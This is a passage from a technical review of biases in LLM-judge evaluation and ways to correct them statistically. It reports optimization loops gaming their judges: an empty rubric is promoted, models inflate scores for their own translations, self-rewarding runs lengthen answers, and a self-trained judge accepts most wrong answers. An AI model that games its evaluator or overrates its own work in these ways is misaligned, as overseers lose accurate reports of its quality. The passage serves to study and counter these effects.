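Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. With 16 items, changes accepted after an earlier winner had taken over were overstated by 5.2 points on average, while their model for fresh items predicts 9.7. This is consistent with lock-in, because a new version that has to beat an inflated score has less room to be overstated itself. But the evidence that lock-in makes the loop reject real improvements is weak. About 14% of late proposals appeared slightly better than the current instruction on the 600 items,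 and the loop accepted almost none of them, but the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. Drawing new selection items every round did not increase the final gain in the one setting Hu and Tang tried.

They also tested stricter rules for accepting a change:

- A significance test accepts a new version only if it wins clearly on the items where the two versions differ. With 16 items, it gave up 7.4 points of real gain on TREC for the 1.5B model and 12.3 for the 7B model.
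- Select-then-confirm picks the best version on half the items and requires it to win on the other half too. It ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average, a difference that could be chance.
- A Bayesian rule shrinks measured gains, using the typical effects of rewrites in a pilot study. It ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 0.1.

Over whole runs, none of these rules beat greedy acceptance, which takes any version that scores higher. With only 16 items, a cautious rule also rejects many real improvements, and missing one early leaves every later round with a worse starting point. The Bayesian rule did improve single decisions on fresh items, so a method that works for a single choice may not help a loop that reuses its test set.

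Reporting the gain accurately is easier than increasing it. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, and the typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget. If a biased judge replaced the program, scoring on unused items would expose the part of the gain due to luck but not the part due to the judge's bias.

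### Loops in which a judge decides

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes prompt-rewriting loops used in production to review contracts, compliance and code. In an early prototype, a judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. These 3s were closer to the human average than the judge's original scattered 4s and 5s. The average error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the empty rubric.

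In that case, the error was in the software around the judge. In another, an incorrect reference label led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules. Wahi concludes that a loop optimizes toward evaluation errors instead of averaging them out. The report collects incidents from test suites of 9 to 100 cases, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured the drift over ten rounds of self-refinement. A model translated a text, criticized its translation, rewrote it, and kept the new version if it gave that version a higher score. A human rater scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from the start and end of the process, on a scale that runs 25 points from worst to perfect.

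| Model | Points by which it overrated its translations at the start | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human rater found no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, the source text described diabetic mice that recovered, but GPT-4's translation described healthy rats that became diabetic. The mistake remained after two rewrites. GPT-4 raised its score for the translation from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human rater gave it −11 both times.

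Some of this growth would occur even with an unbiased judge, because a loop that keeps only higher scores also keeps scores that are high by luck. Judging the final translations again would remove that part of the growth. The measure also counts general leniency as self-bias, unlike the controlled comparisons of self-preference described earlier. The example still suggests a real blind spot, since GPT-4 may have missed the mistake when judging for the same reason it made it when translating. Xu, Zhu and colleagues found that larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias.

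### Longer answers under self-rewarding training

In self-rewarding training, each round changes the model's weights instead of a prompt. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them out of 5. Training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers made the model more likely to write answers like the winner. The updated model then wrote and judged the answers in the next round.

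| | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | **2,552** |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10, judged by GPT-4 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| School mathematics, checked answers | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions, checked answers | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

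GPT-4 gave the later models higher scores, although their accuracy on questions with known answers fell slightly. The lack of progress in mathematics and science isn't surprising, because the training prompts contained little of either. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, three of the researchers also preferred the later models more often, but people can also favor longer answers. Yuan and colleagues noted that longer answers might explain part of the improvement, but they did not measure how much.

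*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) directly measured selection for length in a related method, which scores answers using the model's own probabilities. The preferred answer in each training pair was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. With a small penalty for each extra character, the preferred answer was on average 21 characters shorter.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) controlled length inside the self-rewarding loop. Among answers scoring near the top, the loop chose the shortest as the winner, and among those near the bottom, the longest as the loser. Over four rounds with Llama 3 8B, answers stayed at about 2,000 characters while the length-controlled win rate rose from 26.9% to 35.5%. A version that also trained the model as a judge reached 39.4%.

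That version developed a different bias, toward high scores. The model also acted as a meta-judge, comparing pairs of its own judgements and picking the better one to train the judge on. After one round of training, the meta-judge picked the judgement with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. The average score the judge gave then rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, and scores crowded near the maximum make good answers harder to tell apart.

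Later systems also include length controls. *SERL* (2025), a self-judging method based on pairwise comparisons, weights each win by the loser's length divided by the winner's, so a shorter winner earns more.

### How much of the extra length is bias

The strongest evidence that length growth reflects bias comes from an experiment by Singhal and colleagues, described in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026). They trained chat models with a reward that depended only on length and got most of the improvement that a full reward model had produced. The reward models in that experiment are now several generations old.

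Length growth in recent experiments is smaller and mostly unnecessary. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two models against a fixed reward model, which made their outputs about 10% longer. They then repeated the training with a bonus for shorter answers, but only if those answers scored above their group's average. The outputs became about 32% shorter than under ordinary reward training, and shorter than those of the original models, yet the models kept 98% to 102% of the average improvement. Two methods that mixed length into the reward itself kept only 68% to 76%, because they could turn a good answer's reward into a penalty.

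*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates the effect of the reward from that of the prompts. After training with a reward model on chat prompts, Qwen3-4B's answers had a median length of 970 tokens, compared with about 740 after training on questions with checkable answers. Training with the same reward model on mathematics prompts gave a median of 698, so the reward model did not always lengthen answers. Controlling for length and formatting lowered the win rates of models trained on chat prompts by only 2.4 to 2.9 points and did not change their ranking.

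In current reward training, most of the added length appears unnecessary, and most of the judged improvement remains without it. Real improvement is harder to separate from the effect of length in the 2024 self-rewarding run, because its answers more than doubled in length and nobody adjusted the win rates for that. The later run, in which length stayed constant, shows that such a loop can improve judged quality without longer answers, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier rise was real.

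A rising judge score can also hide losses on other tasks. In the experiment by Weng and colleagues, ordinary reward training raised GLM-4.7-Flash's creative writing score, judged by GPT-4.1, from 47.5 to 80.6. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions that a program can check, fell from 53.0 to 40.1. The length bonus didn't reverse that fall.

Outputs can also grow longer without a judge. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, cites a flaw in GRPO, a common training algorithm, that lengthens answers, especially incorrect ones. It also describes coding agents that repeatedly extended their own programs. In most runs, the code became wordier and its structure deteriorated. Instructions to write good code improved the initial code but did not slow the decline. A team whose outputs are getting longer therefore can't assume that the judge is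 responsible. Judges could also push a loop toward answers that are too short, since the late-2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalize padding.

### Drift that length does not reveal

A loop can exploit its judge without producing longer answers. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems, in a format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. It accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%, and those it accepted were shorter than before. When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma 3 12B, three of five runs showed similar inflation, but with longer outputs.

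Zhou tested whether the judge caused the inflation by replacing its verdicts with a check against the correct answers and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Accuracy then rose by about 3 points, and the gap between judged and actual accuracy did not grow. The size of the gap also depends on how often the model is wrong, since a judge can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers. With normal reasoning, Qwen3-4B was right 84% of the time, and the gap after training was only 9 points.

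The judge could recognize most of these errors if it solved the problem first. When told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but making it write down its own answer before comparing reduced this to 1%. Zhou used a stricter version as a training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate's answer. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match exactly, so it doesn't extend to essays or advice. It stopped the loop from reporting progress that had not occurred, but it didn't make the model more accurate.

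## Correcting the judge with trusted labels and several judges

For essays, advice and most other open-ended work, a team has to measure the judge's errors against trusted labels, a small set of verdicts from experts or objective checks. These labels are expensive, but they can remove biases that nobody has thought of. The team can also average several judges and hope that their errors cancel, which is cheap but doesn't remove any bias the judges share.

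### The prediction-powered estimate

A judge's average score for a candidate settles at Q + B. If experts score some of the candidate's outputs too, the average difference between the judge's scores and theirs settles at B. Subtracting this difference leaves Q. With m outputs that only the judge scores and n outputs that both score:

corrected score = judge's average on the m outputs − (judge's average − experts' average on the n labelled outputs)

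*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this into a general method with confidence intervals. Survey statisticians call the same formula the difference estimator, and the weighted audits used with bandit algorithms are a version of it.

For example, suppose a judge passes 77% of a checkpoint's answers to 10,000 questions. Experts and the judge both mark its answers to another 200 questions from the same source:

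| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The judge passed 80% of these answers and the experts passed 74%, so the judge's pass rate is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from its 77% pass rate on the large sample gives a corrected rate of 71%. This is lower than the experts' 74% because the judge passed a larger share of the small sample than of the large one, which suggests that the 200 questions were slightly easier than usual.

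The corrected score has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the experts' average alone. Without the judge, the same precision would take about 275 labels. A later version, PPI++, gives the judge an adjustable weight λ:

corrected score = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the m outputs − judge's average on the n labelled outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.66, which gives an estimated pass rate of 72% with the precision of about 320 labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' scores for one candidate's outputs, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which in its simulations made each label as informative as about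 1.5 labels without the judge.

The method works with a judge of any quality. Unlike the anchor check and paired rendering for arena ratings, it does not require anyone to name the biased feature in advance. But the labelled outputs must come from the same source as the unlabelled ones, and the team must not have used them to tune the judge.

### Why one shared correction cannot change the winner

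Subtracting the same 6 points from every checkpoint's score cannot change the ranking, so a team has to estimate the judge's error separately for each checkpoint.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows how much a judge's error can differ between models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and scores other models by how often their answers match its own. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 plus 10 more. A agrees with the judge on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong, while B agrees on only 90. The better model gets the lower score because the judge overrates A by 10 points and B by none. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs whenever every model in such a test gets right all the questions the judge gets right.

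Correcting each candidate separately can also do harm, because each correction adds noise. In the example with 200 labels, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If the judge's bias varies between candidates by only 2 points, the correction adds more error than it removes, and picking the highest corrected score is less reliable than picking the highest raw score. The added noise equals the variation in bias at about 340 labels per candidate, or roughly 5,500 for 16 candidates. With fewer labels, a team can shrink each estimated bias toward the average for all candidates.

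The winner's curse also returns. If 16 equally good candidates each have 200 labels, the highest corrected score is about 4.6 points too high on average.

A team that can't collect human labels for each new model may be able to reuse old ones. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ANCHOR, a method for ranking a new model that only automated judges have compared with others. ANCHOR uses past comparisons by people and judges to estimate how strongly each judge responds to human-rated quality and how features such as length shift the judge's verdicts. It then applies both estimates to the new model. On Chatbot Arena data, it had the lowest error of the methods tested.

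ANCHOR assumes that the judge treats old and new models alike, that the measured features capture all of the judge's bias, and that the new model's answers resemble some of those seen before. A judge's preference for a new model from its own family could violate the second assumption. Zhou and colleagues prove that more judge comparisons cannot remove the uncertainty from the limited number of human votes.

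### Correcting for false passes and false failures

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a different correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the judge passes and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it fails. If Q is the true pass rate, the judge's pass rate P is:

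P = Q × q₁ + (1 − Q)(1 − q₀)

Solving for Q gives the correction:

Q = (P + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones. A model with a true pass rate of 60% then appears to have 66%, and one with 90% appears to have 84%. The two errors cancel out only when the true pass rate is 75%. The correction recovers the first model's true rate from its measured 66%: (0.66 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 60%.

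The error-rate formula still works when the labelled answers are easier or harder than those under test. If the judge in the example marks a labelled set in which half the answers are correct, it passes 60% of them, 10 points too many. Subtracting those 10 points from the stronger model's 84% gives 74%, which is 16 points below its true accuracy of 90%. The error-rate formula gives 90%.

However, dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 also magnifies any error in the estimated rates. For the model at 60%, estimating the rates from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers gives a result with a standard deviation of at least 4.3 points, compared with 3.5 points when experts mark 200 of the model's answers directly. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with two equal accuracy rates helps only if both are above about 85%, even in the most favorable case, where half the model's answers are correct. None of the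 seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough to help, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. With its best weight, PPI++ is never less precise than the labels alone, so it is the safer choice when the labelled answers come from the same source as the unlabelled ones.

The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. If the judge is better than chance, correcting every model's score with the same pair of rates cannot change the ranking. It only divides the gaps between scores by q₀ + q₁ − 1, so a wrong ranking looks more decisive.

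*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case. Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to multiple-choice questions. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
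| Error rates shared by both models | **−33.0** (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Error rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives the −33. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each model and distrusting a shared correction when the values differ. That check would have revealed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the two values did not differ significantly.

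### The limit on label savings

Since labels cost far more than judge calls, it would be useful if a good judge could replace most of them. Dorner and colleagues prove that it cannot when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. Their theorem covers pass-or-fail scores. Let b be the model's true pass rate and a the share of its answers on which the judge agrees with the trusted labels. If

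0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

then ρ² is at most 0.5. The multiplier 1/(1 − ρ²) is then at most 2, so the judge can save no more than half of the labels, however many answers it marks. The limit applies to every unbiased method that uses only the scores, with labels on a random sample of answers.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes 10 mistakes. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers, and its 10 mistakes are all correct answers that it also rejects. Half of the answers it rejects are correct, ρ² is 0.44, and each trusted label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. Any other split of the 10 mistakes between right and wrong answers gives a lower ρ².

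High agreement with the experts doesn't guarantee that a judge will save expert labels. If a judge fails 10% of this model's answers at random, it agrees with the experts 82% of the time and reports the right pass rate on average. But its marks are uncorrelated with theirs, so it saves no labels.

The judge can save more labels if judging is easier than the task, or if the judge is much stronger than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. In tests with models from 2024 and earlier, Dorner and colleagues found pass-or-fail multipliers above 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Multipliers were often well below 2, and using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. Labelling only the questions on which candidates disagree, as in the test on bank customers' questions, can save more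 labels because they are no longer a random sample.

### Checking two finalists

Labelling every candidate is rarely affordable, so teams often let the judge choose two finalists and have experts compare them. Suppose experts prefer one finalist's answers with probability p. To detect this with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the team needs the following number of labelled pairs, each on a different question:

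n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For a true preference of 55 to 45, this is (1.40/0.05)², or about 780 pairs. At five minutes a pair, that is 65 hours of expert time.

| True preference | Labelled pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 19,600 |
| 52 to 48 | 4,900 |
| 55 to 45 | **780** |
| 60 to 40 | 190 |
| 70 to 30 | 47 |

A judge can reduce the number of labels needed. The factor-of-two limit doesn't usually apply here, because a judge should agree with experts on more than 55% of pairs. If it agrees with them on 80%, ρ² is about 0.36, and 500 labels plus many judge comparisons can replace the 780 labels. To halve the number of labels, the judge would have to agree with experts on about 85% of pairs.

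Choosing a finalist takes fewer labels than proving that it is better. If the better finalist is preferred 55% of the time, a team that takes whichever finalist wins more of 100 labelled pairs will pick the better one 84% of the time, and the loss from a wrong pick is small.

The labels and the questions must both be new, because a finalist may have won partly through luck on the old ones. The team must also choose the new questions at random, without first looking at the judge's verdicts.

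Labels should cover the outputs that users will see. In the earlier best-of-N example with a rare flaw, a correction based on ordinary answers would miss almost all of the judge's error on the winners, so the team has to run the whole selection on new prompts and have experts label the answers it returns. A modest sample can be enough to show how well selection works. When Landesberg used reference scores for a random tenth of the prompts, GPT-5's estimated share of the possible gain was 23.2% (95% interval 17.3% to 29.1%), compared with 21.0% from all 5,000 prompts.

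As with successive halving, a final check cannot recover a candidate that the judge has already rejected. The experts' labels won't reveal the mistake either, because they cover only the finalists. Suppose the judge has rejected 98 of 100 checkpoints, including the best. Checking five of the 98 at random would find the best one only about 5% of the time, but it could reveal a pattern in the judge's errors. If the terse checkpoints in the sample are as good as the wordy finalists, the team should reconsider the whole shortlist.

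### What a panel cancels

Suppose three judges add 4, 2 and 0 points to long answers. Averaging their scores evens out the differences between the judges, but long answers still gain 2 points.

More generally, if each judge's bias has variance σ_B² across candidates and any two judges' biases have correlation φ, the average of K judges has a bias with variance:

σ_B² × [φ + (1 − φ)/K]

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. A panel of K judges is as good as K / (1 + (K − 1)φ) independent judges, a number that never exceeds 1/φ.

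| Judges in the panel | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.39 | φ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Panels work well against a bias that only one judge has. In the MT-Bench experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen's own scores tied it for first place, but the five judges together ranked it last. Averaging over five judges cuts the effect of one judge's self-preference to a fifth. Panels do little against a bias that every member shares, such as the penalty for padding that Lukassen and colleagues found in all five of the 2026 judges they tested.

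### How correlated judges' errors are

Repeated votes from one model add the least. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B as a judge on 419 difficult pairs of answers. It was right on 46.3% of them with one vote, 47.5% with a majority of three and 48.2% with a majority of five, a total gain of about eight pairs. Since the model was right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Accuracy barely moved because the votes were nearly identical. The correlation between errors was at least 0.94 for the Qwen judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the stronger MiniMax judges. Juries of different models also fell short of what independent votes would achieve.

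In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points on three of four datasets and about equaled it on the fourth. A team needs trusted labels to find the best judge, but if it has them, using that judge alone may work better than a vote.

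Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that people also disagree on. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

More accurate judges can make even more similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was 93.3% accurate. On 300 pairs about safety, the vote was 68.0% accurate, below the three judges' average accuracy of 71%.

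Adding older or smaller models makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open-weight ones, which raised the effective number of judges on the first set from 1.9 to 3.8. This panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than a panel of the three strongest models. On the safety pairs, it was the most accurate panel they tried, at 71.3%.

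The evidence on mixing model families is uneven. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs of judges each paired judges from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, found that judges' errors were more correlated within families (0.53) than between them (0.34). Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat every individual judge.

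These figures describe errors on individual items, so they apply most directly to choosing among answers to one prompt. Many of these errors average out over thousands of questions, but a preference for markdown that the judges share would not. None of these studies measured how strongly judges share such preferences.

Correlated votes also make a result look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare two systems on the same 100 questions, they produce 1,000 votes but no additional questions. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, counting every vote as independent produced a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each question counted once.

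Weighting the judges differently hasn't solved the problem. The stable weighting methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that weighting judges by their estimated reliability improves agreement with people. But the estimates come from the judges' own verdicts, so a judge that shares the panel's bias can look reliable. Hossain and colleagues suggest using trusted examples to choose a voting rule before applying it to new data. Their method chose ordinary majority voting for all eight sets of factual questions they tested.

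### One model auditing another

A second model can read the first one's reasoning and give the final verdict, as an alternative to voting. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Models*, with Qwen2.5-72B as the first model. They added a misleading remark to each question, such as a claim that most people or leading experts had chosen a certain answer, or a statement of the user's own opinion.

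On multiple-choice questions, Qwen alone was right 80.5% of the time, and adding GPT-4o as the auditor raised accuracy to 82.4%. Accuracy reached 88.4% when Wang and colleagues used other questions with known answers to choose an auditor for each kind of remark. Nearly all of the extra gain came from questions that stated the user's opinion, where GLM-5 was a much better auditor than GPT-4o. The method also requires knowing in advance which kind of remark each question contains.

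A model that resists a bias may still be a poor auditor. When the remark claimed majority support, Kimi-K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time on its own but only 40.0% of the time after reading Qwen's reasoning. A team therefore has to test the two models together on labelled examples.

Replacing the judge may be simpler than auditing it. Kimi-K2.5 alone was right 88.6% of the time, averaged over the four kinds of remark, about the same as the best audited system. On pairs of answers with known preferences, GPT-4o alone was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 53.0% when it audited Qwen. Auditing is mainly useful to a team that has to keep its judge for reasons such as cost or a contract. Wang and colleagues placed all the misleading remarks in the prompt, so their results don't show whether an auditor would correct a preference for a feature of the answers themselves, such as length or markdown.
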